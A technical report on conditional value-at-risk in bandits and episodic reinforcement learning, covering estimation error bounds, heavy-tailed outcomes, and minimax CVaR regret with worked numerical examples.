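# Sample complexity and regret bounds for CVaR in bandits and reinforcement learning

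## CVaR, bandits, episodic decision problems and regret

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst α share of cases, where the tail fraction α is chosen between 0 and 1. At α = 0.05, for example, it is the average over the worst 5% of cases. The measure comes from finance, where the outcome is the loss on a portfolio. In machine learning, the outcome is usually the total reward that a decision rule collects, and a learner has to find a good rule by trial and error. The number of trials the learner needs and the reward it gives up along the way both depend on α, because few trials land in the tail when α is small.

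### Quantile and CVaR

Let X be a random return, with higher values better, and let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x. The α-quantile q, which finance calls value-at-risk or VaR, is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ α. If X has a continuous distribution, CVaR is just the conditional average E[X | X ≤ q]. Distributions with jumps need more care, because the event X ≤ q can then have probability well above α. The definition that covers every case is

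CVaR_α(X) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α }.

The shortfall (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return X falls below a threshold b, or zero if it does not. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) start from this form in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, writing τ for α.

The slope of the expression in b shows why its maximum is a tail average. When b increases slightly, the first term grows by the same amount, while the expected shortfall grows at rate F(b), because only outcomes with X below b contribute. The slope of the whole expression is therefore 1 − F(b)/α. The expression rises while F(b) is less than α and falls once F(b) exceeds α, so the maximum is at the quantile q, where F crosses α. For a continuous X, P(X ≤ q) = α, so substituting b = q makes the two q terms cancel and leaves the average of X below q. If the distribution has a jump at q, the formula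 counts only enough of the probability at q to bring the total to α.

The best b need not be unique. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a return that is 0 with probability exactly α and 1 otherwise. The expression inside the supremum is then b − αb/α = 0 for every b between 0 and 1. CVaR is 0, but there is no single correct threshold to identify from the data, which complicates any proof that tries to locate the quantile first.

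CVaR also has a dual form, as a worst case over reweightings of the outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = min { E[ZX] : 0 ≤ Z ≤ 1/α, E[Z] = 1 }.

Here Z multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. One direction of the equality holds because, for any allowed Z and any b, E[ZX] = b − E[Z(b − X)], which is at least b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α since Z never exceeds 1/α. The two expressions are equal when b is the quantile and Z is 1/α on the outcomes below it and zero on those above it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Chow and co-authors that extends this interpretation to sequential decisions. It shows that the CVaR of the total reward equals the expected total reward under the worst perturbation of the environment's transition probabilities within a certain set. A policy with a good CVaR is therefore also robust to errors of this kind in the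 model of its environment.

CVaR's behavior at both extremes of α follows from the dual form. At α = 1, the weights cannot exceed 1 and must average 1, so they all equal 1 and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α goes to 0, the cap on the weights grows without bound, so all the weight can go to the worst outcomes and CVaR tends to the essential infimum of X, which is the lowest value X can take when events of probability zero are ignored.

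### Two arms

Suppose a learner can choose between a safe option that always pays 0.6 and a risky option that pays 1 with probability 0.97 and 0 otherwise. The risky option has the higher mean, 0.97, but the safe option has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05, 0.6 against 0.4. The worst 5% of the risky option's outcomes consists of the 3% of cases that pay 0 and another 2% that pay 1, so their average is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The threshold formula gives the same value, since for b between 0 and 1 it equals b − 0.03b/0.05 = 0.4b, which is largest at b = 1.

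| Tail fraction α | CVaR of the safe option | CVaR of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 or less | 0.6 | 0 |

The ranking flips at α = 0.075, so the choice of α is a substantive decision about what to optimise. Fewer than 5% of the risky option's outcomes are failures, so its 5% quantile is 1, the same as if it never failed. The conditional average E[X | X ≤ q] also fails to capture the risk, because with q = 1 it includes every outcome and equals the mean.

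The example also suggests why CVaR is hard to estimate from samples. If the failure probability were 0.04 instead of 0.03, the mean would drop by 0.01 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 by 0.2, twenty times as much. Yet at the original probability of 0.03, a learner that tries the risky option 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no failures.

### Where the measure came from

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, list them as monotonicity (a position that always does worse is riskier), sub-additivity (pooling two positions does not add risk), homogeneity (doubling a position doubles its risk) and translational invariance (adding a sure amount shifts the risk by that amount). The quantile violates sub-additivity, as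 two independent copies of the risky option above show. Each copy has a 5% quantile of 1, but the chance that at least one fails is 5.9%, so the quantile of their sum is 1 rather than 2. CVaR is sub-additive. In this example it is 0.4 for each copy and about 0.98 for the sum, which is above the 0.8 obtained by adding the two separate values.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave the threshold formula for CVaR and showed that one can optimise over the decision and the threshold together, without computing the quantile first. With sampled scenarios, the portfolio problem becomes a linear program. The paper assumed distributions without jumps, and its sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed that restriction.

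In 2013, Galichet and co-authors proposed a CVaR bandit algorithm meant to limit pulls of risky arms, according to *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020). Gradient-based methods for CVaR in reinforcement learning followed within a couple of years. According to Wang and colleagues, the first regret bound for the CVaR of an episode's total reward came only in 2022, from Bastani and co-authors.

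Here outcomes are rewards and α is always the share of worst outcomes, but notation varies across the literature. Tan and colleagues work with losses, so a high CVaR is bad, and their α is one minus the tail fraction, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here. Rockafellar and Uryasev call that confidence level β, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and use α for the threshold.

### Bandits and CVaR regret

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner has to act in order to learn. There are A actions, or arms, each with an unknown reward distribution. In each of K rounds, the learner picks one arm and sees a reward drawn from its distribution, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run medical trials without adapting the treatment as evidence came in.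 The name dates from the 1950s, when a two-armed version of the slot machine was built for experiments on human learning. The learner must choose between exploring an arm that looks inferior but may have been unlucky and exploiting the arm that looks best so far.

Regret puts a number on how well a learner handles this. Write aₖ for the arm in round k and CVaR⋆ for the highest CVaR of any arm. The CVaR regret is

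Regret(K) = Σₖ [ CVaR⋆ − CVaR(aₖ) ].

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, write the expected regret as a sum over arms of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner pulls it. An arm's gap is the difference between the best CVaR and its own. In the example at α = 0.05, the risky arm has a gap of 0.2, so a hundred pulls of it add 20 to the regret. Most of those pulls gave a reward of 1, more than the safe arm ever gives, but each still adds 0.2 because regret depends on the reward distributions of the arms the learner chose, not on the rewards it received.

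Some papers use the phrase differently and apply the risk measure to the whole stream of rewards that a learner collects. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead bounds the CVaR of the regret itself.

### Episodes with several steps

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action affects the situation the learner faces next. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. The learner plays K episodes, each of which starts in a fixed state and lasts H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state, takes one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. "Tabular" means that the S states and A actions are few enough for the learner to keep a separate count for every pair. Wang and colleagues, and Chen, study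 a version in which the learner knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities. A bandit is the special case S = H = 1, except that the learner has to find out the reward distributions.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Throughout this report, returns lie between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the episode, so an error of 0.01 means the same thing for 10 steps as for 1,000. Papers that let each reward range over [0, 1] have returns of up to H, the number of steps in an episode, and one has to divide their regret bounds by H before comparing them with the bounds here.

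A policy is a rule that picks an action at every step. To maximise the mean return it is enough for the rule to look at the current state and the step number. CVaR is different, because a learner that has already banked a good return can afford a gamble that would be reckless for one still close to the threshold, so policies may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. Each policy π induces a distribution of returns R(π), and the regret over K episodes is

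Regret(K) = Σₖ [ CVaR⋆ − CVaR(R(πₖ)) ],

where CVaR⋆ is now the best value that any such policy can reach. This objective, static CVaR, applies the risk measure once, to the total; iterated CVaR applies it afresh at every step and generally favours different policies.

### Sample complexity and two kinds of bound

Regret adds up the shortfall, relative to the best policy, of every policy the learner uses during training. When only the final policy matters, for example because all the training happens in a simulator, the right measure is sample complexity. This is the number of samples or episodes that suffices to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose CVaR is within ε of the best.

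A low-regret algorithm also yields a good final policy. If the regret after K episodes is at most C√K, the average gap of the policies used is at most C/√K, so a policy drawn uniformly at random from them has an expected gap of at most ε once K reaches C²/ε². A guarantee with probability 1 − δ requires somewhat more episodes. Wang and colleagues describe the conversion as taking the uniform mixture of the policies. For CVaR, the learner has to draw one policy and keep it, because drawing a new one in every episode mixes the return distributions, and the mixture can have a lower CVaR than any of its parts. For example, with α = 0.05, a policy that always returns 0.5 and one that returns 0 with probability 0.025 and 1 otherwise both have a CVaR of 0.5, but choosing between them by a fair coin flip before each episode gives a CVaR of 0.375.

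Regret bounds are either minimax or instance-dependent. A minimax rate is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. Proving it requires an algorithm with an upper bound that holds for every problem, and a matching lower bound showing that every algorithm does at least that badly on some problem. An instance-dependent bound fixes the problem and expresses regret in terms of its gaps. For a fixed bandit, the regret of a good algorithm grows only like log K, whereas minimax rates grow like √K. The rates differ because the hardest problem changes with K, and its gaps are just too small to detect within K rounds.

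### Optimism and the risk-neutral baseline

Most algorithms in this field rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner gives every action the highest value that is still statistically plausible, then acts as if those values were true. In a bandit, this value is the arm's observed average plus an exploration bonus of about c/√N, where N is the number of times that arm has been pulled and c grows only logarithmically. The learner loses little if the chosen arm is good, and otherwise the arm's bonus shrinks with each further pull. If all the optimistic values are true upper bounds, the best arm is worth no more than the optimistic value of the chosen one, so the loss in a round is at most twice the chosen arm's bonus. The bonuses for one arm add up to at most 2c√N over N pulls, and those for A arms sharing K pulls add up to at most 2c√(AK). *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement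 Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) extends the idea to decision processes with an algorithm called UCBVI, which adds a bonus for each state and action while it computes values backwards from the last step. For CVaR the bonus changes sign, because an optimistic CVaR requires a low estimate of the shortfall.

When the objective is the mean, optimistic algorithms achieve regret of order √(AK) in bandits, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general, because with K/A pulls per arm a learner cannot reliably tell apart two arms whose means differ by about √(A/K). Losing that much in each of K rounds adds up to regret of about √(AK).

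For tabular decision processes the corresponding rate is √(SAK). Azar and colleagues state their bound as √(HSAT) for single rewards in [0, 1], where T = HK is the total number of steps. This equals H√(SAK), and dividing by H gives the rate for returns in [0, 1]. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. With 10 states and 4 actions, reducing the average regret to 0.01 per episode takes on the order of SA/ε² = 400,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms.

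Those constants matter in practice. UCBVI attains the optimal rate only after a long initial period, with T of order H³S³A. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reports that a newer algorithm, MVP, attains it for any number of episodes. But in the paper's simulation of a standard exploration test with 5 states and 10 steps, UCBVI's regret had clearly begun to level off by the end of the run, while MVP's had not. Sharpening only the constants in UCBVI's bonus nearly halved its measured regret.

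At α = 1, CVaR regret is ordinary regret, so √(AK) and √(SAK) are the baseline rates for every CVaR bound. How much a smaller α adds to these rates depends first on how well a learner can estimate a tail average from samples.

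## Estimating the average of the worst outcomes from samples

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent returns from one arm or one fixed policy, all between 0 and 1. Their average is typically within about 1/√n of the true mean. For CVaR the error is about 1/√(αn), as if only the αn samples in the tail counted. Simpler proofs give a weaker bound of 1/(α√n). At α = 0.01 the weaker bound is ten times larger, so a learner using it would need a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee.

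### The plug-in estimator

The usual estimator applies the threshold formula to the sample, with the average shortfall in place of the expected one:

estimate = max over b of { b − (1/(αn)) Σᵢ (b − Xᵢ)⁺ }.

Wang and colleagues show that the maximum is at the ⌈αn⌉-th smallest sample, where ⌈αn⌉ is αn rounded up. If αn is a whole number, the estimate is the average of the αn lowest samples. Otherwise, the ⌈αn⌉-th smallest sample gets a partial weight. For example, with n = 30 and α = 0.05, αn is 1.5, so the lowest sample has weight 2/3 and the next lowest has weight 1/3.

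This estimate is too high on average. For any fixed b, the expression in braces has the right expected value, but the expected maximum of noisy quantities is at least the maximum of their expected values. For the risky option in the two-arm example, the estimate after 20 tries at α = 0.05 is the lowest reward seen, which is 1 if there were no failures and 0 otherwise. This estimate averages 0.54, while the true CVaR is 0.4, so small samples make the risky option look safer on average than it is.

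### Bounding the whole distribution function

The most direct error bound starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F̂(x) be the fraction of samples that are at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ, F̂ is within

η = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true distribution function F at every x simultaneously. For returns in [0, 1], the expected shortfall below b is the area under F between 0 and b. An error of η in F therefore changes the shortfall by at most η, whatever b is, and dividing by α gives an error of at most η/α in CVaR.

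With α = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, η is 0.0136 and the bound is 1.36, which is useless because CVaR lies between 0 and 1.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) used the same band more carefully by computing the CVaR of the most extreme distribution it allows. For a lower limit on CVaR, this means moving probability η from the best outcomes to the worst possible one. In the example, η exceeds α, so the entire worst 1% could be zeros and the lower limit is 0 whatever the data. The limit can rise above 0 only once η falls below α, which takes about 18,400 samples.

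The DKW approach has the advantage of working for any source of error in F. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) applies it to samples from a different distribution known to be close to the one of interest, such as the output of a simplified model. The discrepancy between the two distributions is also divided by α. If their distribution functions differ by 0.01, their CVaRs at α = 0.01 can differ by as much as 1, and taking more samples does not reduce this gap.

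### Brown's bound

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, treats the two directions of error separately. For returns in [0, 1], each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true CVaR ≥ estimate − √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)), if the distribution is continuous;

true CVaR ≤ estimate + (1/α)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for any distribution.

Only the lower limit has the better rate, and it requires a continuous distribution. For a continuous return, CVaR is the ordinary average of the outcomes below the quantile, and about αn samples fall there. Roughly speaking, one can then apply Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded variables, to those samples alone. If the distribution has a jump at the quantile, far more than αn samples can lie at or below it, and the argument fails. The upper limit comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality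 to the shortfall at one fixed threshold, which works for any distribution but does not account for how rarely the shortfall is positive.

In the example, the lower limit is 0.45 below the estimate and the upper limit is 1.22 above it. A later bound by Wang and Gao has the better rate in both directions. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) state this bound in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*: the probability of an error of Δ or more is at most 6 exp(−αnΔ²/11), which gives 0.73 in the example. Wang and colleagues point out that the proof of Wang and Gao's bound also appears to need a continuous distribution, although Wang and Gao do not mention this.

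Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, notes that neither Brown's bound nor the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound is always tighter on the risky side, which for rewards is the lower limit. Brown's has the better dependence on α. The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound, which uses the DKW inequality, allows jumps in the distribution and, for rewards, requires knowing only the lowest possible return, so it tends to do better when the highest possible return is very large but rarely occurs. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing bounds of the Thomas and Learned-Miller type as tighter than Brown's.

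### Bernstein's inequality at the quantile

Bernstein's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, takes the variance of the samples into account, and for CVaR the relevant variance is small. At the true quantile q, the shortfall (q − X)⁺ is positive only if X < q, which has probability at most α. The shortfall never exceeds 1, so its expected square, and therefore its variance, is at most α. This holds even if the distribution of X has jumps, because P(X < q) ≤ α follows from the definition of the quantile.

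In the form that Wang and colleagues use, Bernstein's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average shortfall at q exceeds its expected value by at most √(2α ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/n. The learner does not know q, but this does not matter. The estimate is a maximum over all thresholds, so it is at least as large as the expression at b = q. Dividing by α gives

true CVaR ≤ estimate + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(αn)) + ln(1/δ)/(αn).

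In the example, the two extra terms are 0.245 and 0.03. This is the direction that optimistic bandit algorithms need.

Someone who wants to certify a policy needs the opposite direction, a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the truth. It is harder to obtain, because the maximum may occur at a threshold that happens to suit the sample, and a bound at q alone does not rule that out. Wang and colleagues give a two-sided bound for any return in [0, 1], provided n ≥ 25 ln(2/δ):

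|estimate − true CVaR| ≤ √(3 ln(2/δ)/(αn)) + 15 ln(2/δ)/(αn).

In the example, the terms are 0.33 and 0.55, so the supposedly minor term is larger at this sample size. With a million samples, the total is 0.04.

A short argument from the dual form of CVaR gives a better constant. We mark every sample that belongs to the worst α share of the true distribution, breaking ties at the quantile at random so that each sample is marked with probability exactly α. By the dual form, the estimate is the smallest weighted average of the samples in which no weight exceeds 1/(αn), so any allowed weights give an upper bound on the estimate.

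If more than αn samples are marked, they can be given equal weights, so the estimate is at most the sum of their returns divided by αn. If αn or fewer are marked, each can be given the full weight 1/(αn), with the remaining weight spread over the other samples. Since no return exceeds 1, the estimate is then at most 1 − (1/(αn)) Σ(1 − Xᵢ), where the sum is over the marked samples. Both bounds have the true CVaR as their expected value, and both depend on an average of n terms, each with variance at most α. By Bernstein's inequality, applied to each bound with failure probability δ/2, the estimate exceeds the true CVaR by at most 0.27 + 0.04 in the example, again without assuming continuity.

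| Bound | Direction | Needs continuity | Width at α = 0.01, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | both | no | 1.36 |
| Brown | true CVaR below the estimate | yes | 0.45 |
| Brown | true CVaR above the estimate | no | 1.22 |
| Wang and Gao | both | apparently | 0.73 |
| Bernstein at the quantile | true CVaR above the estimate | no | 0.27 |
| Bernstein with marked samples | true CVaR below the estimate | no | 0.31 |
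| Wang and colleagues | both | no | 0.89 |

### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is αn, the expected number of samples in the tail, which is 100 in the example. The other 9,900 samples contribute little beyond locating the tail's boundary. To estimate CVaR within ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/(αε²) samples. Bringing the main Bernstein term down to 0.05 takes about 240,000 samples at α = 0.01 and ten times as many at α = 0.001.

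The comparison with 100 ordinary samples slightly understates the error. Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 100 independent draws from the tail within 0.14 of its expected value, about half the width that Bernstein's inequality gives. The additional error arises because the number of samples in the tail is random, with a standard deviation of about 10 here. For a return that is either 0 or 1, this count is the only source of error, since all failures have the same return.

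No estimator can improve on the 1/(αε²) rate for all bounded returns. Consider two returns that take only the values 0 and 1. The first is 0 with probability α and the second is 0 with probability α(1 − ε), so their CVaRs are 0 and ε. Wang and colleagues' calculation shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much each sample helps on average to tell two distributions apart, is at most 2αε² for small ε. Telling them apart therefore takes on the order of 1/(αε²) samples.

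A policy's CVaR takes fewer samples to estimate when its average loss in the tail is small. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) bounds how far the true CVaR of a loss between 0 and 1 can exceed its estimate, and replaces the range of the loss under the square root with the CVaR. At the same α and n and with 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.45 if the average loss in the tail is 1, but about 0.13 if it is 0.1. However, one cannot compute the margin directly from the data because it depends on the unknown CVaR.

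### When the quantile is harder than CVaR

A learner can estimate the average of the outcomes below a quantile without first finding the quantile. For example, let X be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and take α = 0.5. The quantile is 0, because F(0) = 0.5, and CVaR is also 0. If the probability of a 0 were 0.499 instead, the quantile would jump to 1, but CVaR would rise only to 0.002.

With 10,000 flips, the sample quantile is 1 whenever fewer than 5,000 of them are 0, which happens 49.6% of the time. More flips do not help, because this probability tends to one half. No other estimator of the quantile can solve the problem either, because for any number of flips there is a slightly biased coin that produces practically the same data and has a quantile of 1. But the estimate of CVaR from 10,000 flips is 0 if at least half of them are 0, and otherwise it is 1 minus twice the fraction of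 zeros, which is typically about 0.01.

Such a mistake in the threshold b has little effect on the CVaR estimate as long as F(b), the probability of an outcome at or below b, is close to α, because the expression that CVaR maximises is nearly flat there. For the fair coin, it is exactly flat between 0 and 1.

Theorems about estimating the quantile itself assume that outcomes have a probability density, which excludes the coin. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) shows that on the order of 1/ε² samples suffice to estimate a quantile within ε, with a constant that depends on the density near the quantile. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) assumes the density is at least p everywhere and shows that, with n samples, the probability of an error above ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²p²). Halving p therefore quadruples the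 number of samples needed. The paper's method does need the quantile, because it estimates the gradient of CVaR from the samples beyond it.

### Unbounded and heavy-tailed outcomes

All the bounds so far depend on no outcome being worse than 0. Financial losses and waiting times have no such limit, so a single sample can make the plug-in estimate badly wrong. Each sample in the tail has weight 1/(αn), so one that is worse than the rest of the tail by αnΔ moves the estimate by Δ.

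Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, show that the plug-in estimator still works for light-tailed losses, for which the chance of a loss above t falls at least exponentially in t. For small ε, the probability that its error exceeds ε is at most 6 exp(−c α²ε²n), where c depends on the distribution. The error is therefore of order 1/(α√n), with the same dependence on α as in the DKW bound. The theorem also assumes a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Because c is unknown in practice, the bound gives a rate but no usable confidence interval. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* conjectures that α² can be replaced by α for sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

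The plug-in estimator is much less reliable under heavy tails. Assuming only that E|X|ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2, Kagrecha and colleagues show that the probability of an error of a given size falls only like n^−(p−1). This guarantee is nearly the best possible for the estimator, as shown by losses with a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding t is proportional to t^−a. At a = 2, the failure probability can fall as slowly as 1/n, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many samples, compared with about one and a half times as many under an exponential bound.

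Truncation restores the exponential bound. Kagrecha and colleagues replace every sample above b with b and every sample below −b with −b, then apply the plug-in estimator. An extreme loss still counts as one of the worst outcomes, but it can no longer dominate the average. A moment bound limits the bias this introduces. If X > b, then X is at most Xᵖ/b^(p−1), so when E|X|ᵖ ≤ B, the losses beyond b contribute at most B/b^(p−1) to the mean. If b is above the quantile, the bias in CVaR is therefore at most B/(αb^(p−1)).

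If b is large enough to keep this bias below Δ/2, the estimate can miss by more than Δ only when the sampling error exceeds Δ/2. By the Wang and Gao bound, applied to variables with range 2b, this happens with probability at most 6 exp(−αnΔ²/(176b²)). With p = 2, B = 1, α = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, b has to be at least 80, and the bound then requires about 430 million samples at δ = 0.05. The number is this large in large part because the proof treats the clipped losses as if they were spread over the whole range from −b to b.

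Prashanth and colleagues use a different rule that leads to a better rate. They leave the i-th sample out of the tail average if it exceeds (u·i/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), where u is a known upper bound on E|X|ᵖ. The limit is strict for early samples and rises slowly. The resulting error is of order

(1/α)·(ln(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p).

With a finite second moment (p = 2), the error is 1/(α√n) up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence on α is worse than before because a finite second moment bounds the variance of the shortfall by a constant instead of by α. At p = 1.5, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples instead of four times as many.

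*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) proves that without some moment condition, any method that reliably finds the arm with the best CVaR needs infinitely many samples on average. This is because moving a probability of one in a billion to a sufficiently bad outcome can change CVaR by any amount while hardly affecting the data. Finding the arm with the best quantile needs no moment condition, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

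Given a bound B on a moment of order above 1, Agrawal and colleagues construct confidence intervals from all the distributions that satisfy the bound and fit the data well enough. These intervals are typically narrower than those based on truncation. But the data cannot confirm B, because almost indistinguishable distributions can have very different moments. In some simulations, B follows from the known inputs. For financial returns, Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the moment from past data and adding a generous margin, while accepting that the result may occasionally be wrong.

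## The worst-case regret of CVaR bandits

For rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest CVaR regret that an algorithm can guarantee over K rounds with A arms is of order √(AK/α), up to logarithmic factors. This is the risk-neutral rate √(AK) multiplied by √(1/α). At α = 0.01, the regret is ten times the risk-neutral rate, and a learner needs a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order for every algorithm and a matching upper bound for an algorithm they call Bernstein-UCB.

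### Two arms that rarely fail

The lower bound uses the same all-or-nothing returns as the limit on estimating CVaR. Suppose a risky arm pays 1 with probability 1 − α, a safer arm pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, and both pay 0 otherwise. Their CVaRs are 0 and ε/α, so a difference of ε in failure probability produces a CVaR gap of Δ = ε/α.

To choose correctly, the learner has to detect the difference ε. This is easier with rare failures than with a fair coin, because the variance of a single outcome is about α instead of 1/4. The learner needs on the order of α/ε² samples, which equals 1/(αΔ²) since ε = αΔ. This agrees with the earlier bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in terms of ε is 2ε²/α per sample when ε is not too close to α. If the variance did not shrink with α, the learner would need on the order of 1/(α²Δ²) samples.

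If α = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, then ε = 0.001 and the arms fail 1% and 0.9% of the time. After 10,000 pulls of each, the expected failure counts are 100 and 90, each with a standard deviation of about 10, so the difference is only beginning to show. The gap between the expected counts reaches two standard deviations of the difference in counts after about 75,000 pulls of each arm. For two coins that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, whose means also differ by 0.1, the difference begins to show after about 100 flips of each.

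The two arms have means of 0.99 and 0.991. Picking the worse arm adds 0.001 per round to the risk-neutral regret and 0.1 per round to the CVaR regret.

### From two arms to a lower bound

Wang and colleagues adapt the standard argument for risk-neutral bandits from Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*. They consider an arbitrary algorithm on a problem in which arm 1 fails with probability α − ε and every other arm fails with probability α. Arm 1 is the best, and each pull of another arm adds Δ to the regret. The algorithm pulls the other A − 1 arms at most K times in total, so it pulls at least one of them, say arm i, at most K/(A − 1) times on average.

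Now change arm i alone, so that it fails with probability α − 2ε. Arm i becomes the best, and each pull of arm 1 costs Δ. To do well on both problems, the algorithm would have to pull arm 1 in most rounds of the original problem but not in most rounds of the changed one. Only the rewards of arm i can tell it which problem it faces, and it seldom pulls that arm. Each pull contributes a divergence of at most 2(2ε)²/α = 8αΔ², so the total divergence is at most

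D = 8αΔ²K/(A − 1).

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how reliably any algorithm can tell two such problems apart: the probability of pulling arm 1 too rarely in the original problem and the probability of pulling it too often in the changed one add up to at least e^(−D)/2. Either mistake causes regret of at least ΔK/2, so the expected regrets on the two problems add up to at least ΔKe^(−D)/4.

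It remains to choose Δ. A tiny gap makes mistakes cheap, and a large one makes them easy to avoid. Setting D = 1 gives Δ = √((A − 1)/(8αK)), and the expected regret on at least one of the two problems is then at least

(1/(24e)) · √((A − 1)K/α).

The theorem covers α below 1/2 and requires K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8α)), but this condition on K is too weak. With 1,001 arms and α = 0.0001, it allows K = 1,200, where the formula gives a regret of about 1,680. Regret over 1,200 rounds cannot exceed 1,200, because a learner can lose at most 1 per round. The proof needs α − 2ε to be a valid probability and ε to be small enough for the divergence bound, and K ≥ (A − 1)/α is sufficient for both. When K is smaller than that, the same pair of problems with Δ fixed at 0.35 shows that the worst-case regret grows in proportion to K. A typical arm is then pulled fewer than 1/α times, so an arm that fails with probability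 α may well never have failed.

### Shifting the distribution function

The algorithms that approach this bound are all optimistic, but they differ in how they compute the upper limit on an arm's CVaR.

U-UCB, which Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi proposed in 2018, adds a margin to the plug-in estimate. After N pulls of an arm, the DKW inequality puts the empirical distribution function within

c = √(ln(√2·K)/N)

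of the true one, with a failure probability of 1/K². An error of c in the distribution function can change CVaR by at most c/α, so U-UCB adds c/α.

CVaR-UCB, which Tamkin and co-authors proposed in 2019, applies the same c to the distribution instead of the estimate. The learner lowers the empirical distribution function by c everywhere below the highest possible reward, stopping at zero, which amounts to replacing the lowest share c of the observed rewards with 1. It then computes the CVaR of the altered distribution. For example, if α = 0.05, c = 0.1 and an arm has had 1,000 pulls, the learner ignores the 100 lowest rewards and averages those ranked 101 to 150. When the DKW band holds, the lowered function is at or below the true one everywhere, so the altered distribution is at least as good as the true one and its CVaR is a valid upper bound on the true CVaR.

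The method only requires knowing the highest possible reward, because that is the value it gives the replaced samples. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) points out that the method therefore still works when losses have no upper limit. The paper also shows that the shifted distribution gives the tightest bound the DKW band allows for any risk measure that never rates uniformly better outcomes as worse. To handle heavy-tailed rewards, *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its intervals on the Wasserstein distance, the area between two distribution functions.

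Tamkin and co-authors' regret bound for CVaR-UCB is the same as the one for U-UCB. In both cases, an arm with gap Δ gets at most about 4 ln(√2·K)/(α²Δ²) pulls. Arms with gaps below some Δ₀ cost at most KΔ₀ in total, and the others cost at most 4A ln(√2·K)/(α²Δ₀). The best choice of Δ₀ gives a regret of at most

4√(AK ln(√2·K))/α,

plus a term that does not grow with K. The dependence on α is 1/α, compared with 1/√α in the lower bound.

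Liang and Luo's analysis explains when CVaR-UCB does better than this. The empirical distribution function may already be c too low, and the algorithm lowers it by another c, so the limit for an arm can exceed its true CVaR by as much as a shift of 2c would add. Such a shift replaces the lowest 2c of the outcomes in the tail average with outcomes from just above the α-quantile. These are at most q, the arm's (α + 2c)-quantile, so the excess is at most 2cq/α. U-UCB sets its margin as if q were 1, whatever the data. Keeping q in the calculation multiplies the bound on the number of pulls by q², with q evaluated at the point where 2cq/α = Δ. For an arm whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, with α = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, q is 0.1 and the bound is a hundred times smaller.

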